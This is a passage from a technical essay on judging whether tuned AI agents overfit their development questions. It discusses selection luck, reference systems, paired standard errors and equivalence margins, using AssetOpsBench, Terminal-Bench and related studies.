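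The compression test has a similar limitation. A 128-token prompt is too short to hold the answers to 5,000 questions but could easily hold the answers to 11. If it did, a fresh agent given that prompt would reproduce the inflated score, and the test wouldn't detect the overfitting.

### Reusing small question sets

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, let a language model revise a harness for HotPotQA, using the same 20 questions to suggest changes and to decide which to keep. Averaged over five repetitions, the score on those questions rose by 24 points. On 100 test questions, the revised harness scored 5 points higher than the original after one round, but 2 points lower after ten.

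For example, in one change, the optimiser stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album, which fixed that question. But the agent also retrieved this memory for a test question about a South Korean band's first album, because both questions contained the word "album". Retrieving the memory limited how many source passages the agent kept, and it dropped one it needed. After this change, the agent did worse on 13 test questions and better on none.

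In this experiment, the optimiser received detailed feedback on the same questions used to decide which changes to keep. The result is strong evidence against using one small set both to diagnose problems and to choose changes. It doesn't show how much harm would come from reusing a small validation set when developers see only total scores. The ordinary runs of Bertran and colleagues don't show this either, because their sets were large.

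*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a workflow of that kind. The software splits the questions once, hides the held-out ones from the agents that make changes, and reports only the held-out pass rate after each iteration. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 working questions and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper treats this as evidence of generalisation, but the held-out rise is a net gain of two questions. Its other held-out sets had four to eight questions, so one question changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. For suites of fewer than 20 questions, the workflow uses no held-out set.

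Stricter statistics can't make up for having so few questions. Suppose a developer applied the REUSE rule to 11 questions, testing one candidate per round, with a 5% limit on the chance of any false acceptance and half of that 5% reserved for estimating the size of the gains. In the first round, a candidate could pass by winning on eight questions and losing on none. From the fifth round on, a candidate could not pass even by winning on all 11.

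A team with so few questions would do better to use them all as a working set and write new ones for the final test. If the team makes further changes based on the results of that test, those questions become part of the working set, and the next report needs new test questions.

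## Comparing the same system on both sets

A gap between development and held-out scores describes a system only if that system produced both scores. The mean scores for the two AssetOpsBench phases cover different sets of entries. Mean task completion was higher on the held-out questions, but the entries that ran in both phases did worse on those questions than on the development questions.

### Which submissions are behind each mean

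The development mean covers about 244 runs per question. Since 234 submissions ran to completion, it appears to pool nearly all of them, including first attempts and versions that teams soon abandoned. For the held-out phase, the organisers took only each team's best development submission in each track, which gave 20 entries for planning and 13 for execution. Patel and colleagues report these entries' scores in both phases. The leaderboard score is the percentage of questions completed, so it is comparable to the phase means for task completion.

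| Group | Development | Held-out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 planning entries | 54.03 | 42.73 | −11.30 |
| 13 execution entries | 54.55 | 53.15 | −1.40 |
| All 33 entries | 54.2 | 46.8 | −7.4 |
| Phase means over all runs | 43.3 | 47.0 | +3.7 |

The third row weights each track by its number of entries. For example, the held-out figure is (20 × 42.73 + 13 × 53.15) / 33 = 46.8.

The held-out phase had 35 runs per question. These are probably the 33 entries plus two extra runs, since the counts nearly match and so do the averages, at 46.8% and 47.0%. If so, comparing the phase means amounts to comparing almost every submission with a selection of the best ones. The selected entries had averaged 54.2% on the development questions, 11 points above the pool, so the overall mean could rise even if these entries' scores fell. The other five metrics, including the hallucination rate, have the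 same problem.

A fall of 7.4 points still doesn't prove that the entries overfitted, because one held-out question could account for nearly all of it. No agent completed Q201, while agents completed its development counterpart in 79.1% of runs. If they had completed Q201 as often, the held-out mean would have been 7.2 points higher. Another pair had the opposite effect: agents completed Q11 far more often than its counterpart Q8, which added 4.7 points to the held-out mean. These adjustments are rough, but they show how much the result depends on a few questions.

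The way the organisers chose the entries is another reason for caution, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

### Selection luck

Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent, each with a 50% chance of completing any question. On 11 questions, a version completes 5.5 on average. The chance that a particular version completes at most seven is 0.887, so the chance that all ten do is 0.887¹⁰, or about 0.30. In the other 70% of cases, at least one version completes eight or more. On average, the best of the ten completes 8.0 questions, or 73%.

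The developer would naturally keep that version, but its expected score on a second run of the same 11 questions is 50%. The expected 23-point drop occurs because the version was selected for a lucky score, and it requires no change in the agent or the questions.

Luck affects scores less when agents nearly always fail some questions and nearly always pass others. Agents almost never completed three of the 11 AssetOpsBench development questions, and completed three others about 80% of the time. With the actual completion rates of all 11 questions, ten equally good agents would average 43%, and the best of the ten would average 60%. This 17-point gap probably overstates the effect of luck for a real agent, because the calculation treats the result on every question as chance. An agent that always passes one question and always fails another can't gain from luck on either. However, more attempts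 would widen the gap, and teams could make up to 50 submissions. At least one team completed 31 in a single track.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the other part. In its simplest form, it is:

expected luck = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ = √(s² + e²) and h² = s² / (s² + e²)

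*s* is the standard deviation of the versions' true values, *e* is the standard deviation of the noise in their scores, and σ is the resulting spread of the observed scores. The factor κ depends on the number of versions and is 1.03 for four, about 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes that true values and noise are both normally distributed and that nobody has used the questions for earlier choices.

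For the ten equal versions, *s* is zero and *e* is about 0.15, so the expected luck is 0.15 × 1.54 = 0.23, or 23 points, as before. If the versions' true values varied as much as the noise, the winner would score about 33 points above the average version, and half of that lead would be luck.

Hu and Tang also measured how much higher a chosen system scores on the questions used to choose it than on other questions. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks, such as sorting questions by type or solving maths problems. In each round, the program tried four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. When the program used 16 questions to compare instructions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

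The reported gains were most misleading when the model started from an instruction that was already good. In four such runs on each of two tasks, the program reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points with 16 questions, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points, so nearly all the reported gains were a selection effect.

As a remedy, Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that had not been used to make the choices. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains developers want to measure.

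Lucky choices can also look like overfitting that gets worse over time. Earlier studies found that AI agents in machine-learning contests improved for a while and then declined as they kept searching. They attributed the decline to overfitting. *AIRA_2* (2026) reproduced this pattern with agents that measured their own progress and could change how they split their data. It then fixed the split, hid the answers from the agents and used separate software for scoring. With these changes, the agents' average percentile on the contest leaderboards rose from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72 hours, whereas it had stayed at about 57 under the old arrangement.

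Choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search, or with data the search had not used, also made little difference. If the agents had been memorising the search data, choosing with the unused data should have given clearly better solutions. *AIRA_2* therefore attributes the earlier decline to noisy evaluation. But the new arrangement changed several things at once, and the old one had also allowed bugs that produced perfect scores, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

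A team with several finalists may want to use the same fresh questions both to choose among them and to report a score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing the list of finalists and splitting the fresh questions many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each finalist gets and the other supplies the scores. The average over all splits estimates how well this way of choosing performs on new questions, not the true performance of whichever finalist comes first. A team that needs a figure for one particular agent should therefore still choose that agent before running the final set.

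### Dividing the gap into three parts

To separate selection luck from the other causes of a gap, the evaluator needs the score that won the system its place and four new ones:

1. Freeze the chosen system, including the model version, prompts, tools, stored memory and settings such as temperature. Write down the score that led to its selection.
2. Run it afresh on the development questions, several times per question, and average all the runs. If the agent keeps a memory, restore the frozen version before each run.
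3. Run it on the held-out questions the same number of times, with the same time limits and the same LLM judge. Alternating between the two sets helps, because a change in the model provider's service will then affect both.
4. Run a *reference system*, which nobody has tuned on either set, on both sets under the same conditions.

Let *C* be the score at selection, *D* the fresh development score and *H* the held-out score. Let *R*(D) and *R*(H) be the reference system's scores on the two sets.

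Rerunning the frozen system on the same questions changes nothing except the luck of the runs, so C − D estimates selection luck. The remaining gap, D − H, mixes overfitting with difficulty. The reference system can't have overfitted to the development questions, so its own gap, R(D) − R(H), estimates the difference in difficulty. Subtracting that from D − H leaves question-specific overfitting:

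C − H = (C − D) + [(D − H) − (R(D) − R(H))] + (R(D) − R(H))

Suppose an agent was selected for its score of 0.73 on the development questions, then scored 0.66 when rerun on them and 0.55 on the held-out questions. The reference system scored 0.50 on the development questions and 0.46 on the held-out questions.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | 0.73 − 0.66 | 0.07 |
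| Question-specific overfitting | (0.66 − 0.55) − (0.50 − 0.46) | 0.07 |
| Difference in difficulty | 0.50 − 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.73 − 0.55 | 0.18 |

An evaluator who compared only the first and last scores would see an 18-point drop and might attribute all of it to overfitting, although overfitting accounts for only seven points. Each of the five scores has its own margin of error, and the overfitting estimate combines four of them, so it needs many more than 11 questions to be useful.

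The same numbers also show whether the tuning was worthwhile. If the reference system is the agent before tuning, tuning added 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16 on the development questions and 0.55 − 0.46 = 0.09 on the held-out ones. The difference between these gains is again 0.07. More than half of the improvement carried over to new questions, so the developer should keep the tuned agent even though it overfitted.

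A fresh rerun removes only the luck that varies from run to run. A version may also win because the development questions happen to suit it, and a rerun on the same questions preserves that advantage. The advantage is then counted in the overfitting term, even if nobody wrote a rule for those questions. Much of the excess that Hu and Tang measured is probably of this kind, because their programs kept making choices based on the same 16 questions. Whether or not it is called overfitting, users won't see this advantage on other questions.

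### Choosing a reference system

The calculation assumes that a difference in difficulty changes both systems' scores by the same number of points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, show why a correction for difficulty is necessary and how this assumption can fail. They rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

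Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because researchers had overfitted their models during almost ten years of tuning on the original test sets. Later models, which had more opportunity to overfit, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. Chance couldn't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images the margin of error was only about one point. If such careful copying can produce a set on which models score more than ten points lower, 11 hand-written question pairs can easily differ by as much.

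The harder images lowered some models' accuracy more than others'. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell by 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. An evaluator who used the older method as the reference would estimate the best model's overfitting at 2.9 − 12.5 = −9.6 points, which makes no sense. A reference system should therefore score about as well as the system under test.

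The choice of scale matters for the same reason. Economists use this kind of subtraction to estimate the effects of policies, and call the assumption behind it *parallel trends*. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) discusses how this assumption can hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose a weak reference agent falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the agent under test scores 0.66 on the development questions. If the added difficulty lowers every agent's score by 0.10, the expected held-out score is 0.56. If it instead multiplies every agent's odds of success by the same factor, the expected score is 0.46. An actual score of 0.55 would suggest slight overfitting on the first scale and none on the second. In the earlier example, where the reference scored 0.50 and 0.46, both scales give an expected score of about 0.62, so the choice hardly matters.

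Even two systems with similar averages may score differently on a new set. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model may improve only on questions within a certain range of difficulty, so an average depends on how many questions fall in that range. Each AssetOpsBench set had three work-order questions that almost no agent could answer. A reference agent would score about zero on those questions in both phases, so its scores on them would not show which set was harder for a more capable agent.

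With several reference systems, it is possible to check whether stronger systems lose fewer points. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses reference models to find language models with inflated benchmark scores. It runs 20 of them on the original benchmark and on a similar second one, then fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the first from its score on the second. In its illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the second, a gap of 12 points. The curve predicts that a model with 60% on the second benchmark should get only 37% on the original, so the inflation is 35 points. The simple gap misses most of this inflation because the second benchmark is easier.

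Twenty reference agents would be expensive, but two or three are often available. Good candidates are the harness before tuning and off-the-shelf agents of similar ability, as long as nobody developed them on either set. The comparison requires running each of them on both sets. *DarwinX* (2026) tuned an agent on 94 command-line tasks, froze it and tested it on 41 others. The agent completed 28, more than any off-the-shelf agent tested on the same tasks, which is good evidence that it was the best of the group on new tasks. One would also need the off-the-shelf agents' scores on the 94 tasks to find out whether the 41 were harder.

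For AssetOpsBench, the obvious reference would have been the starter code that every team received. One planning entry, which Patel and colleagues describe as equivalent to the starter code, may indicate how it would have scored. That entry fell from 72.73 to 54.55, a loss of two questions. Two other entries with the same public score also lost two questions. The retrospective treats such losses as a sign of overfitting to the public questions, although it concludes from the phase means that the agent system did not overfit. If the first entry was the unmodified starter code, tuning can't explain its loss. Harder questions or a lucky development run could explain all three losses.

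This evidence is weak because Patel and colleagues had no access to the entry's code and assessed the starter code instead. But their own interpretation also has little support. They credit worked examples in the prompt with reducing overfitting because an entry that relied on them lost 9.09 points instead of 18.18, a difference of one question.

### A flat held-out result on Terminal-Bench

The untuned harness can serve as a reference even when the evaluator isn't interested in the gap itself. Wang and colleagues used it this way in their July 2026 study on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. They split the tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. The initial harness gave the model a single tool for running commands. Software then revised the harness using results from the training tasks, and the researchers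 picked the version that did best on the validation tasks. They ran the initial and selected harnesses on the same 34 test tasks, so task difficulty couldn't favour either one.

In another experiment, they revised the harness and measured its success on all 89 tasks, without holding any out. The last column of the table shows the resulting gain.

| Model | Initial harness, 34 test tasks | Revised harness, 34 test tasks | Held-out gain | Gain on the same 89 tasks |
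|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method generalises poorly and appears "prone to severe overfitting to the training tasks, especially for weaker models". The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since there was no sign of a gain on the held-out set. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains from revising a harness shrank or vanished on new tasks.

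"Severe overfitting" overstates the result. Overfitting requires a gain on the tuning tasks that fails to carry over to held-out tasks, and the gain here was small. Even when the software could tune on the same tasks used for scoring, it added only 2.1 points on average. The held-out result was flat, so the difference due to overfitting is roughly two points. This estimate is inexact because one experiment tuned on 89 tasks and the other on 45. Comparing both harnesses' scores on the 45 training tasks would give a better estimate. The same-task experiment also produced one much higher figure, 79.0%, but it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of that benefit to the repeated attempts.

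There is no clear pattern for weaker models either. The two gains differ by 1.9 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The test set is also too small to rule out a modest benefit or loss. Each score averages 68 attempts (34 tasks, each run twice), so one attempt is worth about 1.5 points, and the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 each amount to about one attempt. A harness that truly improved performance by three points could easily have produced this table. *HarnessCompass* (2026), by contrast, tunes on 50 of the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and tests on the other 450, so a single task moves the held-out score by only 0.2 points.

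A simpler explanation for the flat result is that the revisions did very little. Wang and colleagues suggest that a basic command tool may be enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. In that case, a better harness would hardly help on any tasks, whether or not the software had tuned on them.

### Averages and rankings

In the AssetOpsBench execution track, the average score hardly fell between the public and hidden questions, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden ranking. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, by contrast, every model lost more than ten points but the ranking hardly changed, so the old test set was still a good guide to which model was best.

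An appendix to the retrospective gives the planning track's rank correlation as 0.62 rather than 0.69. The appendix's p-values are consistent with a sample of 11 teams, so its calculation may include only the teams that received a final ranking. Both values indicate a moderate correlation.

The execution track's correlation of −0.13 is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to +0.45. The scores are also coarse, because each question is worth 9.09 points and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. Failing to detect a correlation in 13 teams doesn't show that there is none, so these results don't establish Patel and colleagues' claim that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance".

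Noise alone would produce a low correlation. Suppose the teams' true completion rates have a standard deviation of ten points, and the luck of a single attempt at 11 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 12 points. Then only 100 / (100 + 144), or about 41%, of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between teams. Even if the teams' true ranking were the same on both sets, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would be only about 0.4, which lies inside the confidence interval. The execution agents may have overfitted in different ways, or they may have been so similar that 11 questions were too few to rank them.

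A high rank correlation doesn't rule out overfitting. If every team gained ten points from tuning to the public questions, all of them would lose those points on the hidden ones, and their ranking would stay the same.

When there are few hidden questions, a change in the systems' ranking is weak evidence of overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) compared a public leaderboard for search systems, based on 5,793 queries, with a private test of 45 queries. It repeatedly drew random samples of the queries and ranked the systems again to see how stable the order was. The public leader's rank varied much more on the private queries, where it came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. Some drop is normal for a system chosen for its high score, and with 45 queries it would be hard to distinguish this from overfitting.

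When a ranking is unreliable, the group's average may predict the leader's hidden score better than the leader's own public score does, because of selection luck. In the AssetOpsBench execution track, the public leader scored 72.73, and the average for all 13 entries was 54.55. The leader scored 45.45 on the hidden questions, which was closer to the group's average than to its own public score.

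## Judging whether a difference exceeds chance

An agent's development and held-out scores will differ somewhat by chance, even if the agent is frozen and neither set is harder in general. Part of the difference comes from which questions were chosen, since the agent might have done better or worse on another 11 of the same kind. The rest comes from random variation between runs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods from experimental science to this problem. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and splits the variance of the average score in two:

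variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of runs per question. *V* is the variance of the agent's true success rate across questions, and *W* is the average variance of a single run around that rate. The *standard error*, the typical size of an error due to chance, is the square root of the whole expression.

More runs per question shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

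### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although the agent had not changed. In one example, two runs produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

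From these results, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These counts apply to deciding which agent is better on those 500 tasks, and a claim about other tasks must also allow for chance in which tasks were chosen. For example, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Counting chance in both the runs and the choice of tasks, the standard error of a single run's score is √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Averaging unlimited runs would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks.

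Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to avoid this variation. Scores still varied between runs, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the evaluator would have been measuring a different system. Miller also advises against it, because a lower temperature can turn randomness that reruns would average out into differences between questions that remain however many times the questions are rerun.

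Some runs don't finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the configurations tested on four tasks finished in some runs but not in others. Evaluators should decide before the check how to score unfinished runs, because leaving them out can raise one phase's score more than the other's.

### Three standard errors for one gap

There are three common ways to calculate the standard error of a difference between phases. In the formulas, D is the development phase and H is the held-out phase.

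- **Run-level:** Count every run as a separate observation. With *N* runs and an average rate of *p* in each phase, the standard error is √( p_D(1 − p_D)/N_D + p_H(1 − p_H)/N_H ).
- **Question-level:** Average the runs of each question, then treat the questions as two separate samples. If *s* is the standard deviation of the question averages in each phase, the standard error is √( (s_D² + s_H²)/n ).
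- **Paired:** Subtract the development average from the held-out average within each question pair. If *s* is the standard deviation of these *n* differences, the standard error is s/√n.

The AssetOpsBench data allow all three. The table gives the rates that Patel and colleagues report for each pair, and each change is the held-out rate minus the development rate.

| Pair | Completion, dev. | Completion, held-out | Change | Hallucination, dev. | Hallucination, held-out | Change |
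|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 → Q7 | 0.811 | 0.857 | +0.046 | 0.143 | 0.086 | −0.057 |
| Q8 → Q11 | 0.225 | 0.743 | +0.518 | 0.520 | 0.114 | −0.406 |
| Q114 → Q107 | 0.447 | 0.657 | +0.210 | 0.439 | 0.286 | −0.153 |
| Q106 → Q108 | 0.713 | 0.771 | +0.058 | 0.266 | 0.143 | −0.123 |
| Q203 → Q201 | 0.791 | 0.000 | −0.791 | 0.139 | 0.000 | −0.139 |
| Q204 → Q205 | 0.807 | 0.743 | −0.064 | 0.131 | 0.200 | +0.069 |
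| Q400 → Q403 | 0.008 | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.753 | 0.800 | +0.047 |
| Q405 → Q410 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.731 | 0.800 | +0.069 |
| Q424 → Q411 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.901 | 0.857 | −0.044 |
| Q604 → Q605 | 0.550 | 0.657 | +0.107 | 0.331 | 0.171 | −0.160 |
| Q607 → Q606 | 0.397 | 0.743 | +0.346 | 0.459 | 0.171 | −0.288 |
| Mean | 0.432 | 0.470 | +0.038 | 0.438 | 0.330 | −0.108 |

The means weight every question equally, so they can differ from the published phase means by 0.001. The next table applies the three formulas. If the check were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value.

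| Method | Standard error, hallucination | 95% interval | Standard error, completion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-level | 0.026 | −0.16 to −0.06 | 0.027 | −0.02 to +0.09 |
| Question-level | 0.126 | −0.37 to +0.16 | 0.151 | −0.28 to +0.35 |
| Paired | 0.045 | −0.21 to −0.01 | 0.098 | −0.18 to +0.26 |

The hallucination rate fell by 4.1 standard errors under the run-level method, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But this method treats the 244 runs of Q8 as 244 independent pieces of evidence about maintenance questions, when they are mostly evidence about Q8. It can at best show that the rates differ on these 22 questions, not that they would differ on another 22.

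The question-level method avoids this mistake, and under it the fall is only 0.85 standard errors. However, the method ignores the pairing. Work-order questions have high hallucination rates in both phases and metadata questions have low ones, and the method counts this variation between topics as noise. Subtracting within pairs removes most of it. Miller recommends pairing when two systems answer the same questions, and it also works here because the two questions in a pair have similar hallucination rates (correlation 0.89). With pairing, the fall is 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.037, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 3.7% of the time.

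This is weak evidence of a fall. Q8 and Q11 account for a third of the total. The rate fell in eight of the 11 pairs. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, gives a p-value of 0.23, and a signed-rank test, which also uses how the changes rank by size, gives 0.052.

The paired calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, but four of them are about which faults of Chiller 6 certain sensors can detect. For related questions, Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which sums the deviations within each group before squaring, so a group whose members all deviate in the same direction counts for more. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Treating the four Chiller 6 pairs as one group has a much smaller effect, but it widens the interval for the fall in hallucination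 to about −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

If the runs of each question are independent, variation between them accounts for only about a fifth of the paired variance, so even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.040. Doubling the number of pairs would reduce it to about 0.032.

### What the data can say about task completion

Task completion matters more for the claim that the agents did not overfit, because overfitting should lower it on the held-out questions. It rose by 3.8 points, with a paired interval from −18 to +26 points. The data are compatible with a loss of 18 points, about two-fifths of the development score, and with the 7.4-point fall among the entries that ran in both phases. An evaluator who used the run-level interval would wrongly conclude that any loss was at most about two points.

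The interval is wide mainly because of Q203 and Q201. Without that pair, the average change would be +0.12 instead of +0.04.

None of these standard errors corrects for the different mix of submissions in each phase. They measure how far chance might have moved the result, but if better entries were selected for the held-out phase, they would raise its score in every repetition. Adding questions would make the estimated difference more precise but would not remove this bias.

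### When there are only a few questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators with fewer than a few hundred questions should not rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Confidence intervals based on it are usually too narrow in small samples. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, also performed poorly in their tests.

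No run completed Q201 in 35 attempts. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 35), or zero, which would mean the agents could never succeed. An exact binomial calculation gives an interval from 0% to 10% for the completion rate. The paired intervals above use the t distribution, which allows for estimating the spread from only 11 values but doesn't fully protect against a single extreme difference such as −0.791.

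*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an even smaller comparison. One configuration led another by an average of 0.054 across five tasks, but its lead of 0.300 on one task added 0.060 to that average, more than the whole lead. The author then ran each configuration three more times and averaged the repeats for each task. This left five paired observations rather than 15, because repeated attempts at one task give little information about other tasks.

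*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) shows that a small development set can miss differences between prompts. The study tested a panel of three language-model agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. An optimiser rewrote the agents' prompts in several ways, and two of the resulting versions each got 16 of the 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, one version got 71 right and the other 61, a difference of 8.34 percentage points. The original prompts got 15 development examples and 64 held-out examples right, so both versions beat the original by one example in development, but one of them did worse than the original on the held-out examples.

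Ji presents this as hidden overfitting, but it is at least as much a case of too few questions. A gain of one example out of 24 was hardly evidence of improvement. A score of 16 out of 24 has a standard error of almost ten percentage points, so two versions that truly differed by eight points could easily have tied on the development set.

The held-out difference is probably not just luck. The better version was right on every example that any other version got right, so it was right on all ten examples where these two disagreed. If each version had been equally likely to be right on each of those ten, the p-value would be 0.002. But these were the best and worst of eight configurations, which makes a large difference by chance more likely, and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points.

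### Planning a check that can rule out a loss

Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything, so a claim of equivalence needs its own test. The evaluator declares a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter, and tests whether the true difference is smaller. The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, accepts equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

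For overfitting, the important limit is the one on the side of a loss. An evaluator can plan the check as follows:

1. Choose the smallest loss that would change a decision, such as whether to deploy the agent. Call it *m*.
2. Estimate *s*, the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, from a pilot or an earlier check.
3. Calculate the number of pairs, n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × s² / m², or about 6.2 × s² / m².
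4. Fix the margin and the analysis in writing, then run the check.
5. Claim that any loss is smaller than *m* only if the interval's lower end is above −m.

The 1.64 limits to 5% the chance of passing an agent whose true loss is *m*. The 0.84 gives an agent with no loss an 80% chance of passing. With the spreads from the AssetOpsBench pairs, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Margin | Pairs for task completion (s = 0.326) | Pairs for hallucination (s = 0.148) |
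|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 66 | 14 |
| 5 points | 263 | 55 |
| 3 points | 730 | 150 |

For hallucination, a loss means a rise in the rate. When the formula gives fewer than about 30 pairs, it slightly underestimates the number needed, so adding two or three more is worthwhile.

An agent with a small true loss needs more pairs to pass than an agent with none. If the margin is five points and the true loss is two, only three points separate them, so the number of pairs needed to test task completion rises from 263 to 730.

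The estimate of *s* is often the weakest part of the plan. With only 11 pairs, the true spread for task completion could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.57, so a five-point margin could require from 130 to 800 pairs. Without Q203 and Q201, the estimated spread would be 0.18 and about 85 pairs would be enough. Writing better-matched pairs can therefore save more money than collecting more runs.

A reference system can also reduce the spread. For each pair of questions, the evaluator would subtract the reference system's difference from the tuned agent's difference. If the held-out question is much harder than its counterpart for both systems, most of the mismatch cancels. The evaluator also needs this adjusted difference to separate overfitting from difficulty, so the plan should use the spread of the adjusted differences.

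When the evaluator instead compares a tuned agent with its original version on the same held-out questions, the spread depends on how many questions change between correct and incorrect. Mitra and Mahmud found that with one rewritten prompt, a model gained eight correct answers on 49 legal questions and lost nine, a net loss of one. With one run per version, *s* is roughly the square root of the share of questions whose result changes, so *s* is about 0.59 here. A five-point margin would then require about 860 questions. On a general-knowledge test with the same model, only 14% of results changed, which would reduce the requirement to about 340 questions.

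Miller's own formula includes the number of runs and assumes a test for a difference in either direction. In one example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6. A fixed total number of runs is therefore better spread over more questions, if someone can write them.

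Cost limits how many questions can be tested. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that running an agent on 50 SWE-Bench Verified tasks typically costs $163, or $3.26 per task. At that price, running an agent once on each of the 526 questions in 263 pairs would cost about $1,700. Ndzomga proposes saving money by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The smaller set preserves the ranking of agents fairly well but predicts their actual scores much less reliably. The method therefore suits a leaderboard better than a check for overfitting, which depends on the size of the gap between development and held-out scores.

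### Setting the margin in advance

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can always choose one wide enough to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer language models that use tools, tested a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the finding exploratory because nobody had set the margin beforehand or shown that a seven-point difference would be negligible.

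*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set an equivalence margin of five points in advance and compared models on 635 paired items. One system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2, while another would have needed a margin of 12 points. In a comparison with Opus 4.6, equivalence held only at seven points, so the paper reports near-parity instead of a match. Reporting the smallest margin that would pass is useful even when the planned test fails, because readers can judge whether it is small enough for their purposes.

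For AssetOpsBench, the 90% interval for the change in task completion runs from −0.14 to +0.22. Even if the same systems had run in both phases on equally hard questions, this interval would have shown at most that any loss was below 14 points. Few developers would call a 14-point loss negligible when the average score is 43%.

A difference can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, compared models on 900 matched items in English and Korean. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but it never exceeded 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test at a ten-point margin. With enough questions, an evaluator may detect some overfitting in almost any tuned agent, so the size of the overfitting is more useful to know than whether it is detectable.

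### Testing six metrics at once

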